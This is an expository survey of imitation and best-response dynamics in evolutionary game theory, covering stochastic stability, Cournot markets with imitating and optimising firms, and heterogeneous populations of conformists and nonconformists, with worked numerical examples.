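In road traffic, it matters a lot whether all users have the same costs. *On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games* (2019) summarises what follows from the potential when they do: an equilibrium exists, it is unique if delays strictly increase with traffic, and players who choose good routes with high probability settle near it. When costs differ, there may be several equilibria, and *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) gives an example in which no single outcome attracts the population from every starting point.

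*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies potential games with random payoffs in which all players best-respond at once. With two players and many actions, play quickly falls into a cycle of length two. With three or more players, it usually reached a Nash equilibrium in simulations. Both findings also hold without a potential if the players' payoffs are sufficiently correlated.

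Recent convergence proofs still assume shared costs or a potential. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* proves how fast players who do not imitate others approach an equilibrium in which they all randomise in the same way, but it assumes that all players have the same options and face the same cost function for each resource. *Reward-Rate Congestion Games and Replicator–Dinkelbach Dynamics* (2026) extends a dynamic related to the replicator equation to players who care about reward per unit of time, and leaves games without a concave potential to future work.

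## Which outcome imitators reach when they sometimes make mistakes

In a game with several equilibria, the initial share of players using each strategy determines which equilibrium a population of imitators approaches. If players occasionally make mistakes, the population can move from any state to any other, so in the long run the share of rounds it spends in each state does not depend on where it started.

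Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied symmetric two-action games in which matching everyone else is strictly best. They found that as mistakes become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action earns more when the others are split evenly between the two actions. In the Stag Hunt with a stag worth 3, everyone hunts hare at this equilibrium, because in an evenly split population hunting stag earns 1.5 on average and hunting hare earns 2.

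### Counting mistakes

With more than two actions, the method takes four steps, which rest on a technique of the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell.

1. Leave mistakes out and find the absorbing sets, the smallest sets of states that the players' rules never lead out of. If everybody copies the highest earner, these are the states in which everybody does the same thing.
2. For each pair of absorbing sets, count the fewest simultaneous mistakes after which the rules alone can carry the population from one to the other.
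3. Choose one set as the destination. Pick one move out of every other set, so that the moves lead from everywhere to the destination, and make the total number of mistakes as small as possible.
4. Do this for every destination. The sets with the smallest total contain the stochastically stable states.

Counting mistakes is enough because, as the chance ε of a single mistake shrinks, a route that needs one fewer mistake becomes overwhelmingly more likely. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, shows, as a shortcut, that if leaving a set takes more mistakes than reaching it from anywhere else, that set contains all the stochastically stable states.

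Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, also interprets the mistakes as experiments, or as the replacement of old firms by new ones that know nothing about the market.

### Firms that copy the most profitable firm

The best-known application to imitators concerns firms that sell the same good and choose how much to produce. In the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, taking into account that producing more lowers the price. At the competitive (Walrasian) outcome, each firm produces what would be most profitable if the price were fixed. Firms produce more and earn less at the competitive outcome than in the Cournot-Nash equilibrium.

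In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) considered firms that see one another's outputs and profits, copy the output that earned most in the last round, and occasionally experiment. He proved that the competitive outcome is the only stochastically stable state.

In an example with three firms, the price is 10 − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, and a firm that produces *q* has a cost of *q*²/2. The Cournot output is 2 per firm and the competitive output is 2.5.

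| All three produce | Each earns | One firm switches to | It then earns | The others then earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 5.625 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 3.125 | 2 | 4 | 4.375 |
| 1.5 | 7.125 | 2 | 8 | 6.375 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

A firm that mistakenly raises its output from 2 to 2.5 lowers its own profit, but it lowers its rivals' profits more. It now has the highest profit, so the others copy it, and all three firms end up earning 3.125 each instead of 6. A firm that cuts its output from 2.5 to 2 gains 0.875, but its rivals each gain 1.25 from the higher price, so nobody copies the cut. An action spreads among imitators if it earns more than the other actions in use, even if it leaves everyone worse off than before.

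In this example, a single firm producing 2.5 earns more than the others whenever they all produce some other amount. At price *p*, a firm's profit is *pq* − *q*²/2, which is largest at *q* = *p* and falls evenly on either side, so the firm whose output is closest to the price earns most. If the others produce less than 2.5, the price stays above 2.5 and the firm producing 2.5 is closest. If they produce more, the price is below 2.5 and that firm is again closest. One mistake is therefore enough to reach the competitive outcome from any other uniform state. Leaving it takes two different mistakes in the same round, such as one firm producing nothing while another produces 3.

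Suppose the firms can choose 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10, and each picks one of these at random in one round out of a hundred. From any uniform state other than the competitive one, it takes about 700 rounds on average for some firm to pick 2.5 by mistake. A pair of mistakes that upsets the competitive outcome occurs about once in 12,000 rounds, so the market spends roughly 95 per cent of its time at that outcome. If mistakes are ten times rarer, the waits are about 7,000 and 1.2 million rounds, and the share rises above 99 per cent.

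*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other games in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and the total of all players' actions, and a higher total makes raising one's own action less attractive. Imitators in such games end up acting as if they had no effect on the total. For example, people who share a fishery fish until their time earns no more there than it would elsewhere.

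#### A market with many firms

A market with three firms is not a large game. With 300 firms and a hundred times as many customers, the price would be 10 minus three times the average output. The competitive output would still be 2.5, but the Cournot output would rise to 2.494, and a firm at the competitive outcome could gain only about 0.0003 by changing its output. The competitive outcome would then be an approximate equilibrium, and imitators and optimisers would be hard to tell apart by their output. Copying and best response conflict in this market because it has so few firms.

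#### Unequal costs

The proof also needs firms with identical costs. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount recurs for some fraction of the time. Suppose three firms each produce the competitive output of 2.5, and one has a fixed cost 0.1 lower than the others. If that firm mistakenly cuts its output to 2.4, it earns 3.46 while the others earn 3.375. They copy the cut, although the firm earns more only because of its lower fixed cost. If firms can adjust their output finely enough, a series of such mistakes can take the market far from 2.5. The theorem is therefore fragile, but the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well in the paper's laboratory markets.

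### Firms that remember

Vega-Redondo's firms remember only the last round, so after they have all moved from 2 to 2.5, none of them notices that it used to earn 6. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) let firms remember at least one earlier round as well and copy the output that earned the highest profit in any round they remember. He proved that the stochastically stable outputs are then exactly those from the Cournot to the competitive level.

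In the three-firm market, the firm that slips from 2 to 2.5 still earns more than its rivals. But everybody remembers earning 6 with an output of 2, so the firm goes back. The cut from 2.5 to 2 also fails, as before, because the rivals that stayed at 2.5 earned more in the same round. Outside this range one mistake is enough, as the last two rows of the table show, because the firm that moves to 2 earns more than its rivals and more than anybody earned before.

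Two mistakes can move all the firms from an output of 2 to 2.5. If one firm slips to 1.5 and another to 2.5, the price stays at 4, and the firm at 2.5 earns 6.875, which beats the 6 that firms remember earning at 2. The way back goes through an output of 3. If one firm stops producing while another raises its output from 2.5 to 3, the price jumps to 4.5, and the larger producer earns 9, against 8.125 for the firm still at 2.5. Everyone copies the 3, and they all lose money. A single slip to 2 then spreads, which returns the firms to the Cournot output. Going through 3 does not raise the total in the third step of the method, because the state in which everyone produces 3 takes one mistake to leave in any case. Neither 2 nor 2.5 is therefore harder to reach than the other.

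Alós-Ferrer suggests that such a market would move in near-cycles, with output rising gradually, overshooting the competitive level and then collapsing, though he calls this interpretation risky. His theorem doesn't establish how much time the market spends at each output. *Cournot vs. Walras* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2017) points out this gap and adds that the theorem depends on specific assumptions about demand and costs.

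#### Copying the best average

Memory has a stronger effect if firms compare average payoffs. *Cooperation through Imitation* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 2006) studies players who choose the action with the highest average payoff over all the rounds they remember. If memory is long enough, the only stochastically stable state is the cooperative one, in which everyone takes the action that gives the highest payoff when all take it (for firms, the cartel output).

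In one of their examples, two firms earn 6 each if both restrict output and 4 each if both produce the Nash quantity. If only one restricts output, it earns 3 and the other earns 7. Suppose both have restricted output for a long time and one produces the Nash quantity by mistake. It earns 7, its rival copies it, and in the next round both earn 4. The Nash quantity now averages 5.5, while restricting output, with a single 3 among many 6s, still averages nearly 6, so both go back to restricting output. If a second mistake follows immediately, the Nash quantity's average takes longer to fall below that of restricting output, but the firms still go back if they remember at least 14 rounds. If both firms are producing the Nash quantity, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to move them to restricting output, where both earn 6 and neither ever has a reason to stop.

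This differs from Alós-Ferrer's result because the firms treat a lucky round differently. His firms keep copying an output that once earned 9 until they forget that round, while Bergin and Bernhardt's firms average the 7 with the 4s that follow it. Bergin and Bernhardt also show that three rounds of memory are enough to sustain the cartel output if only the most recent result of each action counts. If firms average over two rounds, output settles strictly between the cartel and competitive levels.

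It is unclear how far this applies to large groups. In Bergin and Bernhardt's proof, the population reaches cooperation when everyone slips to the cooperative action in the same round. Two firms may do that, but a thousand players who each slip once in a hundred rounds practically never will. In some games, large groups may reach cooperation faster through smaller steps. Averages also serve players well only while conditions stay the same, because an old average reflects the market as it was before demand shifted.

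### When copying is far more common than innovation

Counting mistakes assumes that all mistakes are about equally likely. In the Stag Hunt with 30 hunters, it took about 10 mistakes to upset the all-stag state and 20 to upset the all-hare state. If stag hunters made mistakes only with probability ε³, upsetting all-stag would have probability of order ε³⁰, and the population would spend nearly all its time hunting stag. The prediction therefore needs an account of where mistakes come from. In *Imitation and Long Run Outcomes* (Dutta and Prasad, 2011), imitation itself makes mistake rates vary from state to state, which often changes the long-run outcome.

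In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999), one randomly chosen player revises her strategy at a time, usually by copying the best strategy in use. She can make two kinds of mistake. With a small probability proportional to ε, she copies a random player regardless of success. With a far smaller probability, she innovates, picking any strategy whether or not anyone uses it. Innovation is so rare that the whole population is more likely to change strategy through random copying than one player is to innovate.

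Under these assumptions only uniform states last, because copying alone can make a mixed population uniform, but only an innovation can change a uniform one. In a large enough population, a strategy wins if it beats every other in a pairwise contest, meaning that it earns more than its rival whenever only those two are in use and at least half the population uses it. Every move between uniform states starts with one innovation. Random copying then has to spread the new strategy to at most about half the population if it is the winner of the pairwise contest, and to more than half if it is the loser. A third strategy that would do well against the mixture doesn't matter, because nobody is using it.

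This favours cooperation when players can recognise others who use their strategy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. One strategy is to cooperate with anyone who uses the same strategy and defect against everyone else. If half the population uses this strategy and half always defects, its users average 2 and the defectors 1. If the other half always cooperates instead, its users average 3.5 and the cooperators 1.5.

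Cooperation depends heavily on recognition, though. If players using one strategy can pass as users of any other, cooperation disappears. If players recognise their own kind only imperfectly, they punish one another for seeming different even when everyone uses the same strategy, and in one of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples this leaves everyone worse off than in the ordinary Nash equilibrium. The assumption that innovation is rare also becomes more extreme as the population grows. With ten players and ε = 0.1, it implies about one innovation in a hundred billion revisions. With a thousand players, an innovation would have to be rarer than a thousand random copies in a row.

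### Selection in large populations

Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, also assume that mistakes are rare, but their imitators are less precise. At most one player switches at a time, and she may copy a worse strategy, though switches to a better one are more likely. Copying alone eventually leaves everyone using the same strategy, nearly always before the next mistake, so there are usually at most two strategies in use at once. The long-run outcome then depends on how likely a strategy introduced by one player's mistake is to spread to the whole population.

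If 11 players take up a newcomer's strategy for every 10 who abandon it, the strategy takes over about 9 per cent of the time, even in a very large population. If the numbers are reversed, it takes over about 7 times in a million in a population of 100, and its chances shrink exponentially as the population grows. If the two strategies are equally good, its chance is one divided by the number of players. Fudenberg and Imhof use these exponential rates in place of the number of mistakes and look for the smallest total, as in the method above.

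The copying rule can change which outcome is selected. In the Stag Hunt with a stag worth 5, counting mistakes selects stag. Hare is selected instead under one rule that fits Fudenberg and Imhof's assumptions, in which a hunter looks at another hunter and copies her with a probability proportional to her payoff plus 0.1. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunters copy a hare hunter about 21 times as readily as a stag hunter, who earns almost nothing. When nearly everyone hunts stag, they copy a stag hunter only about 2.4 times as readily as a hare hunter. The sum of the logarithms of these ratios over all population shares slightly favors hare, and in a large population that is enough for nearly everyone to hunt hare nearly all the time.

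#### Tit for tat and the size of the population

Fudenberg and Imhof apply their result to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player always cooperates, always defects, plays tit for tat (cooperate first, then do what the other player did last) or uses a related strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. With any finite number of rounds, a large enough population spends nearly all its time defecting. With infinitely many rounds, it spends nearly all its time on tit for tat. For some payoffs, it instead spends about two thirds of its time on tit for tat and one third on the related strategy.

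Population size reconciles the two results. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, mutual defection pays 1, defecting against a cooperator pays 5 and cooperating against a defector pays 0.5. If each match lasts 100 rounds, tit for tat does better than constant defection once about 0.25 per cent of the population uses it. In a population of 100, two players are enough. In a population of 100,000, it takes about 250, and the strategy has almost no chance of spreading from one player to that many by luck. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that populations of moderate size behave as if the game were infinite, if it has enough rounds. A larger population of imitators can therefore cooperate less, even though each pair plays the same game.

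### How long the long run takes

Vega-Redondo's firms reach their long-run outcome quickly because one suitable mistake is enough. In Alós-Ferrer's version with memory, the expected wait until output first falls between the Cournot and competitive levels is of the order of 1/ε, regardless of the number of firms. When a move between outcomes needs many simultaneous mistakes, as in the Stag Hunt, the wait grows exponentially with population size.

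Ellison showed that evolution is much faster when it can proceed through a series of small steps. If each player errs once in a hundred rounds, five particular mistakes take about 500 rounds when each can spread before the next is needed, but about ten billion rounds when all five must happen at once.

In Fudenberg and Imhof's model, the wait affects the prediction itself. They let the chance of mistakes go to zero first and the population grow afterwards. With limits in this order, the thousand commuters are nearly always all on the same road, because copying eventually makes any finite population uniform. Suppose one driver at a time compares herself with a random colleague and copies with a probability of 50%, plus or minus one percentage point for every minute she would save or lose. Starting from an even split, all thousand drivers end up on the same road after roughly 10⁹⁰ comparisons.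 Mistakes would have to be rarer than one in 10⁹⁰ comparisons for the prediction to hold. Fudenberg and Imhof note that the population need not be uniform if the limits are taken in the other order. Commuters who try a random road once in a hundred mornings would stay close to the even split.

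## Markets that mix imitators and optimisers

A market in which every firm copies the most profitable one tends towards the competitive outcome, while a market of optimisers settles at the Cournot outcome. Schipper studied markets with both kinds of firm because he wanted to prove Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that competition drives out firms that do not maximise their profits. In Schipper's model, however, the imitators earn more than the optimisers.

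### Two rules in one market

The model has *n* firms with identical costs, and a fixed fraction θ of them are imitators. Imitators follow imitate-the-best, and optimisers produce the best response to what the other firms produced in the last round. Imitators have to see every firm's output and profit. Optimisers need to know only their rivals' total output, along with the demand for the good and their own costs.

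In each round, each firm has a fixed chance to revise its output, so the firms rarely all revise at once. Occasionally, a revising firm makes a mistake and picks an output at random.

In the three-firm market from the last section, the price is 10 − *Q* and producing *q* costs a firm *q*²/2. Suppose two of the firms are imitators and one is an optimiser. The optimiser's best response is to produce a third of the difference between 10 and its rivals' total output.

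The market no longer stays at the competitive outcome. When every firm produces 2.5, each earns 3.125, and the optimiser's best response to its rivals' total of 5 is to cut its output to 5/3. This raises its profit to 4.17, but it also raises the price, so the imitators, who still produce 2.5, now earn 5.21. They are the most profitable firms, so they don't change their output, and the market settles with the optimiser producing less than the others.

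At the Cournot outcome, no firm changes its output, because the optimiser is already best-responding and the imitators see only one output to copy. But one mistake can upset this. Suppose an imitator mistakenly raises its output from 2 to 20/7, or about 2.86. It then earns 4.90, while the other two firms earn 4.29. The other imitator copies it, and the optimiser cuts its output in response, eventually to 10/7. The imitators now earn about 4.08 each and the optimiser about 3.06. All three earned 6 before the mistake, but neither imitating nor optimising leads a firm to return to its old output.

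### Pseudo-Stackelberg states

Such a market can settle in what Schipper calls a pseudo-Stackelberg state, in which all imitators produce the same output and all optimisers best-respond. The name refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm sets its output independently and another adjusts to it. In a pseudo-Stackelberg state, the imitators earn more than the optimisers, unless all firms produce the same amount and so earn the same.

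In the three-firm market, these states can be found from each imitator's output, *x*. The optimiser produces *y* = (10 − 2*x*)/3, and the price is 2*y*. The firm whose output is closest to the price earns the most. The optimiser's output is *y* below the price, so the imitators earn more than the optimiser if *x* lies between *y* and 3*y*, or between 2 and 10/3. The Cournot outcome is at the lower end of this range. At the upper end, the optimiser produces much less than each imitator but earns as much, so the imitators might copy it, and the market is not at rest.

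One of these states is the pseudo-Stackelberg solution, in which the imitators produce what would be most profitable if the price were fixed. In the example, each imitator produces 20/7, which is also the price. Two real Stackelberg leaders would account for the third firm's response, so they would each produce less than the imitators (20/9) and earn more (5.76).

If the imitators are at any other output in the range, one of them can slip to 20/7 and become the most profitable firm, and the other will copy it. One mistake is therefore always enough to reach the solution, so the wait is fairly short. A mistake can also lead away from the solution. Suppose one of the imitators at 20/7 slips to an output of 5. The price collapses to 0.71, both imitators lose money and the optimiser breaks even. If both imitators copy the optimiser's 10/7 before it revises, the price rises to 5.71. The optimiser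 then raises its output to 2.38 and earns the most, so the imitators copy it again. The optimiser responds by cutting its output to 1.75, and the market settles in a different pseudo-Stackelberg state.

Schipper gives an example with five firms, one of them an imitator, in which single mistakes connect all the pseudo-Stackelberg states. All of these states are then stochastically stable, so counting mistakes doesn't narrow the prediction.

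### How much more the imitators earn

Schipper proves a weak result and a strict one. For the weak result, he assumes that price falls as total output rises, and that optimisers cut their output when their rivals produce more, but by less than the rivals' increase. The market can then settle only in pseudo-Stackelberg states, so in the long run imitators earn at least as much as optimisers.

The strict result also requires that the pseudo-Stackelberg solution exists and is one of these states. A single mistake can move the market from the Cournot outcome to this solution, so the Cournot outcome cannot be the only stochastically stable state. The two kinds of firm earn the same only in the Cournot outcome. Imitators therefore earn strictly more than optimisers on average over the long run.

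This extra condition fails if every unit costs the same to make. Imitators at the solution then sell at cost and make no profit. An optimiser's best response is to produce nothing, which also earns zero, so the imitators have no advantage. The condition also fails if firms can choose only from a coarse list of outputs. If outputs must be multiples of one half, for example, no output in the three-firm market meets the definition of the solution.

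Imitators have an advantage because outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more other firms produce, the less a firm wants to produce. An optimiser facing a large output therefore cuts its own. Schipper illustrates this with two players who each demand a share of a pie and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If an imitator insists on 60 per cent, an optimiser does best by demanding 40.

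The table shows the pseudo-Stackelberg solution in the three-firm market for every value of θ. With *k* imitators, the price is 20/(5 + *k*).

| Imitators | Price | Imitator's output | Optimiser's output | Imitator earns | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 2 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5.56 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 4.08 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | 3.13 | – |

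With no imitators, the solution is the Cournot outcome, and with no optimisers it is Vega-Redondo's competitive outcome. When both types are present, imitators earn a third more than optimisers, but each additional imitator lowers the profits of both types.

The profit gap nearly disappears in the market with 300 firms from the last section, where both rules lead to nearly the same output. If 200 of the firms are imitators, both kinds earn about 3.14 at the solution, with imitators ahead by only 0.0003. In a large game of this kind, a firm's choice between the two rules hardly affects its profit.

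### Whether selection removes the optimisers

Friedman meant his argument to justify treating firms as if they maximised profits. Schipper concludes the opposite for his market, because if imitators earn more, any process that favours the more profitable rule will remove the optimisers.

In an earlier version of the paper, he modelled this as a series of market days. Firms keep the same rule all day, and each day lasts long enough for the market to reach its long-run outcome. Overnight, more firms adopt the rule that earned more. The only stable population consists entirely of imitators. In the three-firm example, selection moves the market down the table, and profit per firm falls from 6 to 3.13. The first imitator earns less than it did as an optimiser, but its rule spreads because the other firms' profits fall even more.

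Schipper expects the objection that his optimisers aren't very clever, since they respond only to the last round. He answers it for three kinds of smarter optimiser.

- Optimisers who remember a longer history would adjust more slowly, but the outcome would probably be the same.
- Optimisers who can predict what the imitators will do still have no better response to a large output than a small one. If they find an output that earns more than the imitators do, the imitators will copy it, and the advantage disappears.
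- Optimisers who decide to copy the imitators bring about the competitive outcome, where each of them would gain by cutting its output. Copying works as a commitment, and an optimiser doesn't want to make it.

These arguments are informal, and the one about prediction leaves out what an optimiser can gain by being copied. Suppose the imitators are at 20/7 and revise in every round. An optimiser that plans ahead could raise its output from 10/7 to 2 for one round. This lowers its profit from 3.06 to 2.57, but the imitators now earn only 2.45, so they copy it. In the next round, all three firms produce 2 and earn 6. The optimiser hasn't stayed ahead of the imitators, as Schipper predicted, but its profit has nearly doubled, and selection no longer favours either type. If it then produces 3.2 for one round and 10/7 from then on, the imitators follow it to the cartel output, where each firm earns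 7.14.

Schipper accepts that his result would probably fail if the imitators remembered more than one round, as Alós-Ferrer's firms do.

#### Firms that choose their rule

*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) challenges Schipper's claim about selection with a model in which firms revise their rules as well as their outputs. A firm can adopt only a rule that some firm already uses, and it may adopt the rule of any firm with the highest average profit. Each firm's average covers its profits since it last revised its rule. Firms sometimes make mistakes when choosing a rule, as they do when choosing an output.

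Without mistakes, the firms end up either all optimisers at the Cournot outcome or all imitators with the same output. One mistaken change of rule can then move the market from the competitive outcome to the Cournot outcome. In the three-firm market, suppose three imitators have each been earning 3.125 when one starts to best-respond. It earns 4.17 in its first round as an optimiser, and its rivals earn 5.21. But if the rivals' average profits include at least two earlier rounds at 3.125, those averages are below 4.17, so the rivals may adopt the new rule. Once all three are optimisers, they move to the Cournot outcome.

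One mistaken change of rule can also turn the firms back into imitators. If an optimiser at the Cournot outcome becomes an imitator, its output and profit stay the same. Since the two rules do equally well, the others may switch too. If one firm then produces 2.5 by mistake, all three can end up at the competitive outcome.

Ding and colleagues prove that if mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about outputs, both outcomes are stochastically stable. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, many other outcomes are stable as well. In their example with four firms, the cartel output is 10, the Cournot output is 15 and the competitive output is 18, but imitators may all produce any whole number from 0 to 60.

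Much of the disagreement with Schipper is about when firms judge a rule. On Schipper's market days, they do so after mistakes have had time to move the imitators to a larger output, when the optimiser does badly. In Ding and colleagues' model, they may judge a new optimiser after a single round and compare its profit with what they earned earlier. The market can also reach the Cournot outcome if the new optimiser has not yet been able to change its output, because all firms then still earn the same and the others may adopt its rule by chance.

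### Copying the average

The imitators discussed so far copy the most profitable firm. *Imitation Dynamics in Oligopoly Games with Heterogeneous Players* (Lindeman and Ochea, 2024) studies imitators that copy the average output, partly because a market experiment suggested that people do this. It examines whether such imitators help a market reach the Cournot outcome, which optimisers can miss if they all revise their output at the same time.

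In every round, each market gets a new group of *n* firms drawn at random from a large population. Demand is linear and every unit costs the same to make, so an optimiser produces half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from its rivals. It expects them to produce last round's average output.

Suppose every firm in a market of *n* firms produces one unit more than the Cournot output. Each optimiser then expects *n* − 1 extra units from its rivals and responds by producing (*n* − 1)/2 units less than the Cournot output. With two firms per market, the error halves and changes sign each round. With three, it changes sign but stays the same size, and with four or more it grows until prices or outputs hit zero. Reghinos Theocharis pointed out this problem in 1960. Schipper's market avoids it because his firms do not all revise together.

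Imitators dampen these swings. If a share *s* of the firms are imitators, they repeat the extra unit while the optimisers overcorrect, so the next round's average differs from the Cournot output by

*s* − (1 − *s*)(*n* − 1)/2.

The error shrinks if this number is above −1, which means that

*n* < 4/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The threshold is 3 firms without imitators, 7 if half the firms imitate and 39 if nine in ten do. A market with a hundred firms is stable only if more than 96 per cent of them imitate. But some optimisers have to remain, because if every firm copies the average, any output they all share will persist.

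#### Rules that differ in cost

Lindeman and Ochea then let firms switch to whichever rule has recently earned more, after subtracting the cost of using it. At the Cournot outcome, both rules lead to the same output and the same profit, so only their costs matter. Let *C* be the extra cost of best-responding, and let β measure how strongly firms react to differences in earnings. The threshold then becomes

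*n* < 3 + 4*e*^(β*C*).

If imitating and best-responding cost the same, half the firms use each rule, and the threshold for the Cournot outcome to be stable is 7 firms. If best-responding costs more, most firms imitate and the outcome is stable in larger markets, with up to 13 firms when β*C* is 1. If imitating costs more, the outcome is stable only in smaller markets, with up to 4 firms when β*C* is −1.

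When firms react very strongly and imitation is the more expensive rule, nearly all of them best-respond and the threshold approaches 3. Lindeman and Ochea report that complicated fluctuations can then occur with only three firms per market. If imitation is instead the cheaper rule, they put the threshold's limit at 7. However, their formula for the share of firms using each rule implies that nearly all firms imitate, so the Cournot outcome is stable for any number of firms.

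They also simulated markets in which the two rules cost the same and firms react weakly to differences in earnings. At seven firms per market, output starts to alternate between two levels. As the number of firms rises further, the cycles get longer and eventually give way to chaos. The optimisers' outputs swing more than the imitators'.

Lindeman and Ochea's third kind of firm is rational. It knows the shares of each rule in the population and what every kind of firm will produce, although it doesn't know which kinds it will meet. If only rational firms and imitators are present, the Cournot outcome is stable for any number of firms. With all three rules, this holds only if being rational costs nothing extra. If it does cost extra and the other two rules are free, the threshold is

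*n* < (7*e*^(β*C*) + 1)/(*e*^(β*C*) − 1),

where *C* is now the cost of being rational. In a simulation with β = 3 and *C* = 1, this gives 7.42. Output repeats every ten rounds with 13 or 14 firms per market, and with more it becomes chaotic. The rational firms would prevent the swings, but few firms pay to be rational, because near the Cournot outcome the free rules earn just as much.

#### Why the optimisers survive

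Drawing new groups in every round also weakens Schipper's argument about selection. In his single market, an optimiser that cuts its output raises the price for the imitators it competes with, who gain more than it does. With new groups every round, most imitators are in other markets and don't benefit. Suppose there are many markets like the three-firm one, and nearly all firms are imitators producing 2.5. Each optimiser earns 4.17. The two imitators in its market earn 5.21 each, but the average imitator earns only slightly more than 3.125, so optimising would spread. Schipper's conclusion holds when all the firms compete in one small market.

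### Games in which players want to match

Optimisers and imitators interact differently when actions are strategic complements, meaning that a player wants to do more of something when others do more of it, as in the Stag Hunt.

Kaarboe and Tieman's *Equilibrium Selection under Different Learning Modes in Supermodular Games* (1999) studies a mixed population of imitators and optimisers in such games. Schipper notes that in their model the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, while his market can also rest at other states. In a Stag Hunt with a large group, for example, all hunters face nearly the same odds of meeting a stag hunter, so an optimiser's best response is also the action that earns the most. Imitators copy it, and everyone ends up hunting the same animal. In Schipper's market, an optimiser's best response leaves it with a lower profit than its rivals, so imitators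 do not copy it.

Kaarboe and Tieman also found that the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone. In the Stag Hunt, this means everybody hunts stag, even in cases where equally likely mistakes would favour hare. Their result relies on the assumption that optimisers can see how their payoff compares with what is possible in the game, and experiment more when it is low. Hare hunters who get 2 and know that 3 is possible try something else more often than stag hunters do, which makes the hare equilibrium easier to leave. The expected wait for the better equilibrium is fairly short, even in a very large population.

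## Populations of conformists, nonconformists and imitators

Most of the imitators described so far copied players with the same payoffs as their own. The commuter who copied a driver living beside the motorway entrance was an exception, but her situation is probably the normal one in a large group. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (Le, Rajaee and Ramazi) models a population of imitators, conformists and nonconformists in which each player has her own payoffs. Such a population can have several equilibria or none, and its players may keep switching strategies forever. How much this switching matters depends largely on the size of the population.

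### The model

Each of *n* players chooses between A and B and plays against the whole population, including herself. Her payoff from each action is linear in the number of A-players. Her threshold is the number of A-players at which the two actions give her equal payoffs, so it is *n* times the threshold from the first section.

Players revise their actions one at a time, in any order. An optimiser chooses a best response to the current number of A-players. An imitator copies the highest earner in the population, even if their payoff functions differ. If the best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player earn the same, the imitator keeps her action. Each imitator has the payoffs of a conformist or nonconformist group but doesn't use them when choosing. Except in a tie, all imitators would therefore choose the same action at any given moment, even when their interests are opposed.

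### Which populations settle

A population of only conformists always settles, which can be shown with a total like the one in the beach example. Here the total is the sum of all A-players' thresholds, minus 0 for the first A-player, 1 for the second, 2 for the third and so on. If each player counts only the others, a conformist with a threshold of 5 who joins A when 8 others are on it adds 5 to the total and subtracts 8, so it falls by 3. If she leaves A when only 2 others are on it, the total loses 5 and regains 2, so it again falls by 3. Every switch lowers the total, so the switching must end.

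Nonconformists make the opposite choice. Each of their switches raises the total, and they also settle. They may not settle, however, if players count themselves, as they do in the model of Le and colleagues. Suppose a group of nonconformists has a threshold of 10.25. When 10 people are on A, another joins, and when 11 are, one leaves, because no player accounts for the effect of her own switch. The population then keeps moving back and forth between two neighbouring states.

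When the two types mix, conformists push the total down and nonconformists push it up, so it can cycle. The smallest example is matching pennies, in which a conformist tries to match the other player and a nonconformist tries to differ. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023), in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, describe the exact form of these fluctuations in finite populations as an open problem.

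Fu and Ramazi (2020) proved in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* that a population made up only of imitators always settles if they all have conformists' payoffs or all play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Endless fluctuation in such a population must therefore come from imitators with nonconformists' payoffs. These imitators earn more from the rarer action, but copying the top earner makes that action common.

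### Seventy-five players, four equilibria

An example from Le and colleagues has 20 imitators and 55 optimisers in five groups. This report adds the names in the table to tell the groups apart.

| Group | Players | Plays A when the number of A-players is |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant nonconformists | 9 | below 26.75 |
| Strict nonconformists | 20 | below 10.25 |
| Early conformists | 15 | above 23.5 |
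| Middle conformist | 1 | above 31.5 |
| Late conformists | 10 | above 40.75 |

This population has four equilibria.

| A-players | Who they are | Best-paid A-player earns | Best-paid B-player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9 tolerant nonconformists, 15 early conformists | 22.8 | 52.6 |
| 30 | 15 imitators, 15 early conformists | 45 | 45 |
| 36 | 20 imitators, 15 early conformists, the middle conformist | 67.2 | 45 |
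| 46 | 20 imitators, all 26 conformists | 104.1 | 68.3 |

In the equilibrium with 36 A-players, imitators can be misled by copying players whose payoffs differ from their own. The best-paid players are the early conformists, who earn 67.2 with A, so every imitator plays A. An imitator with the payoffs of a tolerant nonconformist earns only 3.6 with A and would earn about 38 if she switched to B. But she compares the top earners on each side, neither of whom shares her payoff type, so she will stay with A as long as the early conformists do well.

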